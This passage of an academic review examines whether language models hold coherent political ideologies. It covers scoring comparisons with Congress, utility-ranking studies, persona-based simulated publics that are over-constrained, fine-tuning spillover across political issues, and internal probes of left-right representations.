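The study's description of the models as "essentially split 50/50" between the parties on most items is about right for the cases but not for the bills. On the bills, the median model sided with the party it favored more often 79 percent of the time, which is nearly as one-sided as the average model was on the survey and more one-sided than the median voter.

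The comparison with people has a more serious problem, which is that the researchers scored people and models differently. They scored members of Congress and justices by how often they voted with the majority of their own party, or of the justices on their side, but scored every model by how often it matched the Republican majority. If the two party majorities agree on half of all bills, a Democrat who never breaks with the party has a variance of 0 under the method used for people. Under the method used for models, the same Democrat has a variance of 1, the same as someone voting at random, because the Democrat matches the Republicans only on bipartisan bills. A perfectly loyal Republican would score 0 under either method.

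It is not entirely clear how the researchers treated votes on which the two majorities agreed. If they counted them as matches with the Republicans, the imaginary Democrat's problem applies in full. If they left them out for the models, then the models were scored only on contested votes, while the humans also got credit for votes on which the parties agreed. Both possibilities exaggerate the gap. A fairer test would use only contested votes for everyone. The choice of party would then make no difference, since a vote against one majority is a vote with the other.

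Even so, the models probably follow party lines less closely than politicians and judges do. In a separate calculation, the researchers measured how often each model agreed with the justices appointed by each party, and most models agreed with both groups at similar rates. On bills, most models also split their agreement between the parties more evenly than members of Congress did. A loyal Democrat would have agreed with the Democratic side noticeably more often.

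The models may have had less information than members of Congress, who know who sponsored a bill and how their leaders want them to vote. The study suggests that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. Converse thought constraint depended on knowing which positions go together, and a respondent who lacks this knowledge will look unconstrained whatever opinions they hold. Eight of the 40 models given the court cases chose "Neither" in more than half of them.

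Comparing the tests suggests a different kind of inconsistency. If models differed in general outlook, those that were more conservative on the survey should also be more conservative on bills. But GLM 5 Turbo was among the most liberal models on the survey and among the most conservative on bills, and Phi 3.5 MoE was the reverse. These are only the extreme cases the study names, and GLM 5 Turbo often gave no usable answer when the researchers reworded the survey prompt, so missing answers might explain part of its shift. A correlation between the two sets of scores across all the models would be more informative.

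A scale will give a position to any set of votes, including one with no political content. The votes of Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, on bills depended heavily on the order of the options. It still ranked among the most liberal legislators on a scale covering all the Congresses, and among the most Republican when the researchers counted agreement with members of the 118th Congress alone.

### Centrist or mixed

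The study's account of offsetting positions takes a side in a dispute about human voters. Someone who gives a mix of liberal and conservative answers might be a centrist on most issues, hold strong views in both directions, or have no real views. In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) argue that many of these people are centrists and that the other two groups are smaller. They give the example of a voter who opposes both raising the federal minimum wage to $20 an hour, a conservative answer, and lowering it to $5, a liberal one. The voter's answers are mixed only because the questions offered no option in between.

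To separate the three groups, they fitted a statistical model that assigns each respondent to the type that best predicts their answers.

| Type | Probability that respondent *i* says yes to question *j* |
|---|---|
| "Downsian", with a position *x* on a left–right scale | 1 / (1 + exp(−β_j(x_i − α_j))) |
| "Conversian", with real views that do not fit the scale | λ_j, the same for every Conversian |
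| Inattentive | .5 |

The Downsian formula is the item-response model with β and α in place of *a* and *b*. About 73 percent of respondents were Downsian. The researchers called respondents in the middle third of the Downsian scale moderates and inferred that they held centrist views on individual issues.

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in *Moderates*, a reply that reuses the title, object that the Conversian formula uses the same λ_j for everyone in the category, so all Conversians must share one combination of views. If libertarians fill the category, people who are liberal on economics and conservative on morals have to be classified elsewhere, usually in the middle of the Downsian scale, because their liberal and conservative answers cancel out. Since the Downsian category is a line and the Conversian category is a single point, most people will be nearer the line whatever their politics.

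Broockman and Lauderdale tested this with invented voters, 5,000 of whom had unrelated views across 15 issue areas. The method classified three quarters of these voters as Downsian, and labelled them moderates about twice as often as it did invented voters who had a single ideology. They also generated data that matched the correlations in the original surveys but in which everyone belonged to the same type. The method still found about the same proportion of Downsians.

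The centrist reading therefore cannot rest on this method alone, but that does not establish the opposite reading.

Broockman and Lauderdale rely on other studies for that. One found that, on the typical issue, only 18 percent of voters support a policy more moderate than both parties' policies. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* presents their reply as showing that mixed strong opinions describe most voters better, but in the reply they conclude more cautiously that the centrist interpretation remains in doubt.

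The same limit applies to the models' answers. A yes-or-no question groups mild supporters with extreme ones, so it rarely shows how strong a position is. One of the survey's policing questions asked about a national registry of officers investigated or disciplined for misconduct, which people with very different views of the police could support. Other questions are more revealing. GPT-4o supported a single public health-care programme covering all Americans, which is a strong position in American politics.

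Broockman and Lauderdale recommend asking about a range of policies on each issue, including moderate ones, and asking the same people more than once. Both are easy to do with a model. A researcher could ask about minimum wages from $5 to $20 in small steps and see where the answer changes. A centrist model would give answers near the middle of the range on most issues, while a model with offsetting views would give answers near opposite ends on different issues.

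### Choices that fit one ranking

Another kind of consistency, unrelated to political ideology, is that a respondent who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this standard to 23 models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, in both orders to offset any tendency to choose the first option.

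They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers expressing how much the model values each outcome, that would reproduce its choices. Each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², which allows for some inconsistency:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that falls below a value. If the mean utility of *x* is one unit higher than that of *y* and both utilities have a variance of .5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict the model's choices, the closer those choices are to a single ranking.

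Larger models fitted better and were less likely to choose in circles, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, whereas the largest models produced one in under 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

A consistent ranking is a weaker kind of organisation than an ideology. Suppose someone assigned a random number to each of the 500 outcomes and always chose the outcome with the higher number. The choices would never be circular, but knowing some of the numbers would not help anyone guess the rest. A consistent ranking therefore shows that the respondent has a settled order of preference, but not whether a general outlook produced it. It also counts against the idea that large models choose at random.

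Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether these preferences affect anything besides the choices themselves. They first repeated the measurement with seven models. The fitted rankings predicted 94 percent of choices held back from the fitting, and 92 percent of those between political policies. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

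The prize made no detectable difference. Judges who could not see it preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6 percent). The models were able to do better, since judges preferred their work 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt urged the models to make an effort. Some prizes also affected the work, which was worse when winning would fund something harmful than when the prompt named no prize. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence of a motive. This matters less for a test of constraint, because Converse's test concerned how opinions fit together and did not require them to make anyone work harder.

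*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found a similar gap between survey answers and behaviour. In its experiment, 1,523 Americans discussed policy proposals with the models that had the most conservative and most liberal positions on four issues. When the models were not told to take a side, their measured positions had no detectable effect on what people supported afterwards. Instructing them to argue for a side increased the effect by more than 10 percentage points.

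A model's choices can also fit a ranking while its numerical answers are inconsistent with each other. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked what that user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model says the user would pay $300 for one room and $360 for another, and both have the same listed price, it should also say that the second room could cost $60 more before the user stopped preferring it. Depending on the model, the two kinds of answer differed to a statistically clear degree in 42 to 88 percent of such comparisons, and in 2 to 13 percent they clearly implied a preference for different options.

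Even the best possible set of values missed the models' answers by 2 to 6 percent of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels. This does not contradict Mazeika and colleagues, whose test needed only the order of preferences, not their size in dollars. The models were also estimating someone else's preferences, which may be harder than ranking their own. People's stated prices also change with the framing of a question, and Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so the models may be no less consistent than the users they stood in for.

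## Simulated citizens are more constrained than real ones

When one language model answers as thousands of personas, their opinions on unrelated issues correlate much more strongly than those of real citizens.

### How a simulated public is made

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) traces the method to an influential 2023 proposal by Lisa Argyle and colleagues. For each participant in a real election survey, Argyle's team wrote a first-person backstory from the person's race, gender, age, party and other details, and had GPT-3 answer in that character.

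Bang and colleagues used shorter descriptions. One persona is a white man in his thirties with a college degree, who thinks of himself as a strong Democrat and a liberal. The researchers gave the model a survey question and told it to answer as this person would, with a single number. Where possible, they recorded the probability of every option. Because each persona copies a real respondent, the simulated public has the same mix of people as the survey, so differences in how opinions correlate cannot come from differences in who took part.

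### Party explains too much

Barrie and Cerina used 28 models to build simulated publics and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with those in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The personas were substantially more constrained than the survey respondents, as measured by both the first component's share and effective dependence. Controlling for the demographic traits used in the personas reduced constraint far more in the simulated publics than in the real one.

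Part of that second result is expected. Two real women of the same age, race and education still differ in their upbringing, work and friends, and these differences can link their opinions on one issue to their opinions on another. When each question is asked in a new conversation, only the demographic description can connect a simulated respondent's answers, so controlling for it should remove nearly all the constraint. It is more surprising that a few demographic traits link simulated respondents' opinions more strongly than everything in real people's lives links theirs.

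Barrie and Cerina also found that the simulated publics overemphasised the main dimension of the human data and lacked its secondary structure. A public whose opinions vary along only one dimension has liberals, conservatives and people in between, but no distinct place for someone who is liberal on economics and conservative on morals.

Bang and colleagues measured where the extra constraint comes from. Their first survey covered 622 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The second covered 856 people who answered 12 questions in the 2024 General Social Survey, and the third covered 1,284 people who rated federal spending in five areas. The table gives each simulated public's result as a multiple of the human one.

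| Model and survey | Correlation between issues in different domains | Gap between the parties | Spread within each party | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Mechanical Turk | 1.73 | 1.84 | .91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.39 | .83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen, federal spending | 1.58 | 1.55 | .87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma, Mechanical Turk | 2.80 | 1.76 | .56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.56 | .63 | 3.21 |
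| Gemma, federal spending | 2.04 | 1.76 | .62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, Mechanical Turk | 4.65 | 2.23 | .41 | 7.56 |

Two separate samples of real people differed by less than 10 percent on the first three measures and by at most 20 percent on the last, so sampling error cannot explain these results. Correlations within a domain, which are already high among people, were less inflated, at 1.2 to 2.4 times the human level. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure, but it was the only model that answered all of a persona's questions together.

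The last column looks out of proportion to the two before it, but it follows from them. For two parties of equal size whose average answers are a distance *D* apart, with a standard deviation *s* within each party,

share of variance explained by party = D² / (D² + 4s²)

If party explains 10 percent of the variance among real people, multiplying *D* by 1.84 and *s* by .91, the multiples for Qwen, raises that share to 31 percent. The multiples for GPT-6.1-Sol raise it to 77 percent. Two issues will correlate at .77 if party explains 77 percent of the variance in each and they have nothing else in common.

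Party explains much less of the constraint among real Americans than among simulated ones. Across the 47 issues that Baldassarri and Gelman analysed, the average correlation between an issue and party identification was .17. If party were the only link between two issues, they would correlate at about .17 × .17, or .03. The actual average correlation between issues was .15, and .12 for issues in different domains. Most of the weak constraint therefore did not come from party.

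Baldassarri and Gelman called this pattern "partisans without constraint". Even in 2004, after correlations between issue positions and party had risen by about .05 a decade, 85 percent of Republicans either did not call themselves conservative or took a non-conservative position on abortion, affirmative action or health insurance. Almost 90 percent of Democrats likewise either did not call themselves liberal or took a non-liberal position on one of these issues. A model that infers a persona's opinions mostly from party will misrepresent these people, who make up most of the electorate.

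Bang and colleagues say that, in Converse's terms, the simulated public answers like a population of ideologues. Each persona's answers do fit a single outlook, but the prompt supplies that outlook by giving every persona a party and an ideological label. A real interviewer does not remind people of their party before each question, so the simulated answers may be this consistent only because the models are following the prompt.

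*Answering the persona, not the person* shows that that explanation is insufficient. Its 14,000 personas, matched to real respondents in 28 countries, included no party or left–right position. Each gave the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and how much they cared about 21 things, such as following traditions or being rich. Two models answered each question in a separate conversation. Across 15 questions, the human answers had nearly ten effective dimensions and the models' answers had about five. These figures correspond to a root-mean-square correlation between questions of about .20 among people and .36 to .38 in the simulated publics.

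The descriptions also explained about 70 percent of the variance in each model's answers, compared with 19 percent in people's. Error in the human answers cannot account for the difference, because even if half the human variance were error, the descriptions would explain only 38 percent of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran at temperature zero, but GPT-5-mini ran at its default setting with much the same result.

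### Adding randomness

Bang and colleagues tried to make the simulated people less predictable by raising the temperature, telling the model that real people often hold mixed views, and giving each persona a backstory.

The instruction alone lowered correlations between domains by at most about 15 percent, leaving them well above the human level. It also made members of the same party even more alike on every model and survey. With the instruction, all of Gemma's personas gave the same answer to a question about allowing an atheist to teach. Personas may have become more alike because they all received the same sentence and moved in the same direction.

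Other combinations lowered the correlations to about the human level, but mainly by making the answers more random. Bang and colleagues checked this by measuring reliability, the correlation between two independent answers from the same simulated person, and comparing it with real people's consistency over ten days. The next table shows Qwen's results on the Mechanical Turk questions, after an adjustment that makes each party's simulated members choose each option as often as its real members do. The first two columns are multiples of the human value. The last is the distance between the simulated and human correlation matrices, so lower is better.

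| Personas | Correlation between domains | Reliability | Error in correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Demographic description only | 1.21 | .52 | 1.65 |
| Higher temperature | .86 | .34 | 1.48 |
| Instruction about mixed views | 1.06 | .44 | 1.52 |
| First-person backstory | .86 | .33 | 1.51 |
| Life story written by the model | 1.02 | .43 | 1.46 |
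| Existing backstories matched to respondents | .66 | .59 | 1.87 |
| Description only, noise removed | 1.66 | .94 | 2.54 |
| Life story, noise removed | 1.65 | .99 | 2.29 |
| Stable personal deviations | 1.10 | .95 | 1.68 |

The life-story public looks successful by its correlations, but possibly only because noise is masking the constraint. Its members are less than half as reliable as real people.

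To show that the constraint was still there, the researchers removed the noise by sharpening each persona's probabilities, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Their setting turned a 60–40 preference into a near certainty. The personas became about as reliable as people, the correlations between domains rose to about 1.65 times the human level, and the personas in each party converged on that party's most common pattern of answers.

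The noise also makes opinions appear to change when nothing has happened to change them. Over ten days, real respondents moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other in 8.1 percent of cases. Simulated publics run on Qwen did so in 14.9 to 18.1 percent of cases, so a researcher who surveyed one of these publics twice would report about twice the true amount of change.

Among human respondents, the correlation between the two waves was .65 for strong partisans and .75 for independents, well above the .3 to .5 that Smith reports for Converse's panels. This does not refute Converse, because the waves were ten days apart rather than two years, and some people may have remembered their answers. But if weakly partisan citizens mostly answered at random, independents' answers should have been less stable than partisans' answers. Partisanship is only a rough substitute for interest in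 politics, which these surveys did not measure.

Qwen's personas were noisy even without the remedies. With nothing added to their descriptions, they were only 52 percent as reliable as people. Gemma's demographic personas were about as reliable as people, but raising the temperature barely weakened the correlations because the model's probabilities were already concentrated on one answer. GPT-6.1-Sol's answers were at least as reliable as human ones for every type of persona tested. All three models showed excess constraint, but the severe loss of reliability occurred mainly in Qwen.

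### Stable deviations from the party line

Real people differ from others in their party, and most of those differences are still there ten days later. Suppose party accounts for 20 percent of the variance in every answer and nothing else links the issues. Answers on different issues will then correlate at .2, whatever makes up the other 80 percent. If that 80 percent is all random, answers to the same question asked twice will also correlate at only .2. If 60 of the 80 points instead come from people's lasting views on the particular issue, the correlation between the two occasions rises to .8, while the correlation between issues stays at .2.

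Bang and colleagues' remedy, Latent-Predisposition Personas, writes such lasting views into the prompt. It first randomly assigns each persona a fixed level of attention to politics (25 percent high, 35 percent middling and 40 percent low). It then randomly sets how important the persona finds six values, including tradition, security and personal success, and where the persona departs from others who share its politics.

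The most engaged personas have no stated departures from the views of others of their politics, which follows Converse's view that constraint is concentrated among people who pay attention. Moderately engaged personas are "about the same" as others of their politics on 48 percent of issue domains, and low-engagement personas on 19 percent. One low-engagement persona is a strong Democrat who is noticeably more liberal than his fellow liberals on regulating banks, somewhat more conservative on climate and noticeably more conservative on taxes. The researchers then sharpen the personas' probabilities so that each answers consistently, and adjust the totals to published survey results.

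On Qwen, this produced correlations between domains that roughly matched those of humans, and 95 percent of human reliability. The simulated citizens changed sides in 7.4 percent of cases. When Bang and colleagues compared methods at 90 percent of human reliability, theirs had the lowest error in correlations for both open models on all three surveys, though its lead was slight for Gemma on federal spending. Longer prompts do not explain the result, because replacing the values and deviations with hobbies and routines raised the error on Qwen from 1.68 to 2.10.

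The remaining errors are large. At matched reliability on the Mechanical Turk questions, the error was 1.65 for Qwen and 1.70 for Gemma, against 1.10 for a second human sample. On federal spending, the error was about twice the human figure. Gemma's improved personas were also much too rigid, changing sides in only 0.4 percent of cases. GPT-6.1-Sol applied a stated deviation to every question in its domain, which raised correlations within domains to about twice the human level. With totals matched within each party, GPT-6.1-Sol's error was 2.22, against 1.91 for the best alternative.

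The value priorities are the part of the method most likely to supply a missing second dimension, since they cut across party and can affect several issues at once. Including them reduced the error on Qwen but raised it on Gemma. Most of the method's success seems to come from the separate deviations, which make opinions follow party less closely but do not necessarily organise them in another way.

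Simulated people also react more strongly than real people to what they read. In another test, personas saw a news-style argument about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus before rating federal spending. The argument shifted real people's ratings on the topic it addressed by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for Qwen's demographic personas and 0.39 to 0.48 for the improved ones.

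### Knowing which opinions go together

The evidence is more favourable to models when they are tested on predicting which opinions tend to go together. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, surveyed 376 Americans on 64 statements about society. They then gave GPT-4o an unnamed person's answer to one statement and asked it to predict that person's answer to another, covering every pair of statements and every possible first answer.

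The correlations in GPT-4o's predictions matched the human ones well, with a correlation of .77 between the two sets. Similar wording does not fully explain the match, since the figure was still .72 for pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning. Among people, for instance, wanting the government to prioritise climate change correlated at .58 with believing that more guns are bad for society.

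GPT-4o was much worse at judging how strong the connections were. Human correlations clustered around the middle of a range from −.65 to .76, while the model's were concentrated near −1 and 1. The procedure makes this more likely because it records only a single best guess for each starting answer. Suppose the five starting answers, from 1 to 5, lead to guesses of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. A line fitted to these guesses rises by only .4 per step, but the correlation is .89 because there is no spread of answers around each guess. Among people with the same trend and an ordinary spread of answers, the correlation would be about .4. Ma and Powell also tried repeated sampling and asking for probabilities, but neither made much difference.

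GPT-4o also predicted individuals' answers fairly well. Given three or eight of a person's other answers, it was exactly right 40 to 45 percent of the time. A statistical model trained on the survey was right 44 to 50 percent of the time, and chance would give 29 percent. The small gap between the two models suggests that much of what GPT-4o missed was hard to predict from those answers.

In Converse's terms, GPT-4o had learned "what goes with what," but it overestimated how reliably opinions go together. This is consistent with the simulated publics, whose opinions mostly go together in the right directions but do so too often.

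A statistical method with no knowledge of language can simulate survey answers as well as language models can. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer 68 workplace questions as members of a sample of 263 Lithuanian employees. They scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched human answers, including in their distribution, correlations and differences between groups. The best model scored .81. A Gaussian copula fitted to other employees' answers, which generates random answers with the same frequencies and correlations, scored .82. The real answers of the people being simulated scored .89.

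The copula was fitted to 163 other people's answers to the same questions, whereas the models were given only job and demographic details, so the comparison is not a fair test of social knowledge. The result is still a warning for anyone who already has some survey data and is considering using a language model to generate more. The ranking also depends on how the score weights its parts, and the best model moves ahead when group differences and the modelled pathway from attitudes to performance count for more.

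The audit found that the models' answers were more coherent than people's on a subject far from party politics. The questionnaires contain scales meant to measure different things, such as doing one's own tasks well and helping with work beyond them. By a standard test, 33 percent of the pairs of scales were too closely related to tell apart in the human answers, compared with an average of 67 percent in the models' answers. Each model answered all 68 questions in one go, which may have helped it answer consistently.

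Exaggerated group differences do not seem to be what makes the simulated opinions too coherent here. Changing a persona from a non-manager to a manager, or the reverse, moved the models' answers by .49 standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of .46. Changing gender moved them by only .06. The inflated party gaps in American simulations may be specific to party, or to politics, and opinions can become too coherent without exaggerated group differences.

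### What a simulated public reveals about the model

Li and colleagues suggest that models give a group's most common answer because training rewards them for being right. If a group splits 60 to 40 between two views and the model cannot tell who holds which, it will be right 60 percent of the time by always giving the majority view. If it instead gives each view as often as the group does, it will be right only 52 percent of the time (.6² + .4²).

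Giving every persona its party's most common answer turns weak constraint into perfect constraint. Suppose the two parties are equal in size, 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans take the liberal side on each issue, and party is the only thing connecting the issues. Any two issues will then correlate at just .04. Among the personas, however, all the Democrats will be liberal on every issue and all the Republicans conservative, so the correlation will be 1.

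Li and colleagues' argument does not fit the training of a base model, which penalises the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The best strategy under that rule is to reproduce the 60–40 split. The argument applies better to later training that rewards one best answer, or to a model run at temperature zero. It also cannot fully explain the results for Qwen, whose personas were over-constrained even though their probabilities were broad and the spread within each party was close to the human level.

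*Answering the persona, not the person* describes the model as a judge estimating what someone with a given profile would say. The models' answers correlated at .55 to .59 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, but at only .26 to .28 with the answers of the particular person behind the profile. Real people's answers correlated with the estimated average at .44. A forecaster should leave out individual quirks that can't be inferred from the profile. But in a simulated public made of such forecasts, opinions will be too closely connected, because averages lack most of the variation that weakens the connections between real people's opinions.

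Researchers can study how a model represents society by changing the descriptions they give it. In the European data, personal values accounted for more than half of what the profile explained in Gemini's answers and about 70 percent in GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third in people's. When the researchers withheld the most influential detail for a question, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. The models seem to rely on a few details about a person at a time and to substitute others when those are missing.

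Bang and colleagues found something similar when they stated personas' deviations from the party line on only three of the five Mechanical Turk topics (climate, financial regulation and infrastructure). On Qwen, this made almost no difference to how strongly opinions on the other two topics correlated with the rest, although someone who departs from their party on several issues might well do so on others. Opinions about veterans' care and taxes still correlated with the rest at 1.53 times the human level, compared with 1.55 for personas with no deviations.

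## What ties a model's opinions together

A persona that names a party gives the model an outlook to follow. Without a persona, the average model still gives liberal answers to about four in five survey questions, so something in the model must produce that pattern.

Converse thought that most people get their packages of beliefs from the society around them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* describes other pressures on people, such as discomfort at holding conflicting views and embarrassment at contradicting themselves in public, and points out that language models face none of them.

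Training could connect a model's positions. People who defend gun control in one paragraph often defend higher taxes in the next, and a model trained to predict their writing will learn that the two go together. Instruction tuning could also push every answer the same way, perhaps because the people rating replies prefer a certain tone. That would make the answers one-sided without connecting them. A third possibility is that the model might encode which positions go together and use that information when asked for its own opinions. These explanations are compatible, since tuning could select one of the outlooks the model had learned from text.

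### Before and after tuning

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* gave its 46 survey questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families. Each version answered every question five times with "support" listed first and five times with "oppose" first, and the researchers kept its most common answer to each. The counts below are calculated from the paper's reported percentages and variances.

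| Model | Conservative answers, base | Conservative answers, tuned | Variance, base | Variance, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 17 of 41 | 9 of 42 | .97 | .67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 of 46 | 8 of 46 | .77 | .57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 of 45 | 9 of 46 | 1.00 | .63 |

Base Falcon and base Qwen were more mixed than the median voter (.79), and base Llama was about the same. Tuning brought all three close to the level of strong partisans (.61). It also moved them left, by 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama, to around −2.75 on a scale where the average strong Democrat is at −3.06. Llama moved least because its base version was already at −1.73. Shifts on the 2024 survey questions were in the same direction.

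The variances measure only one-sidedness, so they are weak evidence for the study's suggestion that tuning makes a model's positions more coherent.

All three models moved left, and the fall in variance largely reflects that same shift. Training that made every answer slightly more liberal would have the same effect. For Llama, the whole change is a net shift of four answers.

In these three families, the base models' most common answer was the same under both orders more than 85 percent of the time. Coin flips would match half the time, so an even mix does not mean that the models answered at random. However, swapping the order cannot detect a model that favours the word "support" wherever it appears.

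The researchers dropped a fourth model family, Mistral Nemo, because its base version chose the first option on every question. This was reasonable, since such answers have no political content, but it leaves only three families in a comparison the researchers call exploratory.

A model's answers can become more one-sided while becoming less consistent across rewordings of the same question. The previous finding is therefore not necessarily contradicted by the work of Moore and colleagues, cited in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025), in which base models were more consistent across rewordings than tuned ones, especially on controversial topics. Suppose a base model gives liberal answers to half the questions and keeps every answer when the wording changes, while a tuned model draws a new answer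 for each wording, with an 80 percent chance of a liberal one. The tuned model is far more one-sided, but its answers to two wordings match only 68 percent of the time (.8² + .2²).

### Teaching a model one issue

A more direct way to look for connections is to change a model's position on one issue and see whether its positions on others change too. Researchers can do this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Unlike an argument placed in the conversation, fine-tuning leaves no conservative text in the prompt for later answers to match.

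Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 left-leaning or right-leaning answers about a single topic. They first removed questions that touched on the other topics in the study. Both models' positions on those other topics still usually shifted in the direction of the training. For example, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. In a further test, 100 right-leaning answers about gender substantially shifted Llama's positions on race and the economy, though its position on immigration barely changed until the researchers added more answers.

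The wording of the prompt may exaggerate these shifts. It asked for a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology", and although it allowed a neutral position, it may have led the models to take sides more often than the questions alone would have. The models also moved in the expected directions on the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire, so the result does not depend entirely on the original questions.

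Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used much milder material. They wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions, in dry academic prose, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set. Another model then scored the fine-tuned models' replies on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. On average, the right-leaning training moved these scores .19 to the right and the left-leaning training moved them .17 to the left. Answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly moved.

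The size of the effect varies a good deal. The same training moved Gemma-3, a smaller open model, by only .04 to the right or .09 to the left. On a set of multiple-choice survey questions, GPT-4.1's partisan score went from .05 to .01 after right-leaning training and to .07 after left-leaning training. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the right-leaning model differed clearly from the original in only two of ten subject areas, while the left-leaning one differed in all ten.

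Their explanation is that the model picks up an identity from the training answers and applies it to other topics. This would be possible because the model learns from text by many writers whose economic views come with particular views on crime, as in the packages of beliefs Converse described. A model trained on answers expressing a snobbish appreciation of classical music fits the explanation well. It gave right-leaning answers about transgender people but moved left on the environment, a combination of views that some professors might hold.

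Training also spread some effects that were not part of a political outlook. After a model was trained on right-leaning economics, its extremity score rose from .09 to .28 on prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, but it rose about as much on hard-left prompts, from .11 to .31. Many of these prompts pushed toward extreme answers, so the training may have made the model less resistant to such pushing in general. Right-trained models also became more likely to choose a right turn at a fork in the road, which suggests that some of the connections depend on the word "right" and have little to do with politics.

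Fine-tuning can also disorganise a model's positions. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model rated its agreement with nine political statements. Before fine-tuning, it put at least 95 percent of its probability on a single number for all but one of them. Training it to prefer coastal or southern sports teams spread its ratings out and sometimes moved their centre. When asked to justify their ratings, the retrained models sometimes gave irrelevant or contradictory explanations. A shift on an issue unrelated to the training is therefore weak evidence of constraint unless the new positions also fit together.

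### Left and right inside the model

If one outlook affects many answers, researchers should be able to find a trace of it inside the model. Each layer of a model represents the text it processes as a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple statistical rule used to predict something about the text, such as its author's party, from a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights define a direction, and the further along it a text lies, the more Republican the probe's prediction.

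*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) trained probes on the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B as it read 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At the layer chosen for further tests, the average probe scores for Republican and Democratic tweets differed by 1.94 standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would identify the party about 83 percent of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4 percent of the time. The model therefore represented more about partisanship than its answers showed.

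Tam then pushed the model's internal numbers along this direction while it completed sentences. Its completion of "Medicare for All would" described a more equitable system after a push to the left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. Pushing along the same direction also changed how the model wrote about the minimum wage and Bernie Sanders, as one would expect if an outlook connected these issues. But the control was imperfect, since the completions opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed, and some pushes produced invented quotations from real politicians.

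Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, also report such directions, with similar perspectives lying closer together. Members of Congress combine their positions much more predictably than citizens do, so a probe trained on their tweets will find a direction that reflects the parties' packages of positions. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, warn that a single axis can conflate several political concepts, such as economic and moral conservatism.

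Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that carry a change in political stance from one issue to another. They fine-tuned left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four models on each of six topics, then compared the activity of individual neurons, the small units that do much of a model's computation. About 4 percent of neurons differed strongly between the two versions on every topic. Copying the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model shifted its answers to the right across topics. When the researchers copied the activity of neurons specific to one topic, mostly the answers on that topic changed.

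Zhang and colleagues also froze the general neurons, so that fine-tuning could not change their output. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the measure of spillover, averaged over the six training topics, from .63 to .42. When they froze randomly chosen neurons instead, it was .69. The general neurons therefore account for some of the connection between issues, but about two thirds of the spillover remained, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

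### Constraint that is known and constraint that is held

A model can describe which positions go together without following that pattern in its own answers. Constraint is known if the model can list what liberals think about guns, taxes and abortion, and held if its answers without a persona also follow the pattern. Freeder and colleagues found that people who know which positions go together have more stable opinions, so the two are related among citizens. In a model, known constraint is poor evidence of held constraint. For example, GPT-4o's predictions of strangers' attitudes in Ma and Powell's study show only known constraint.

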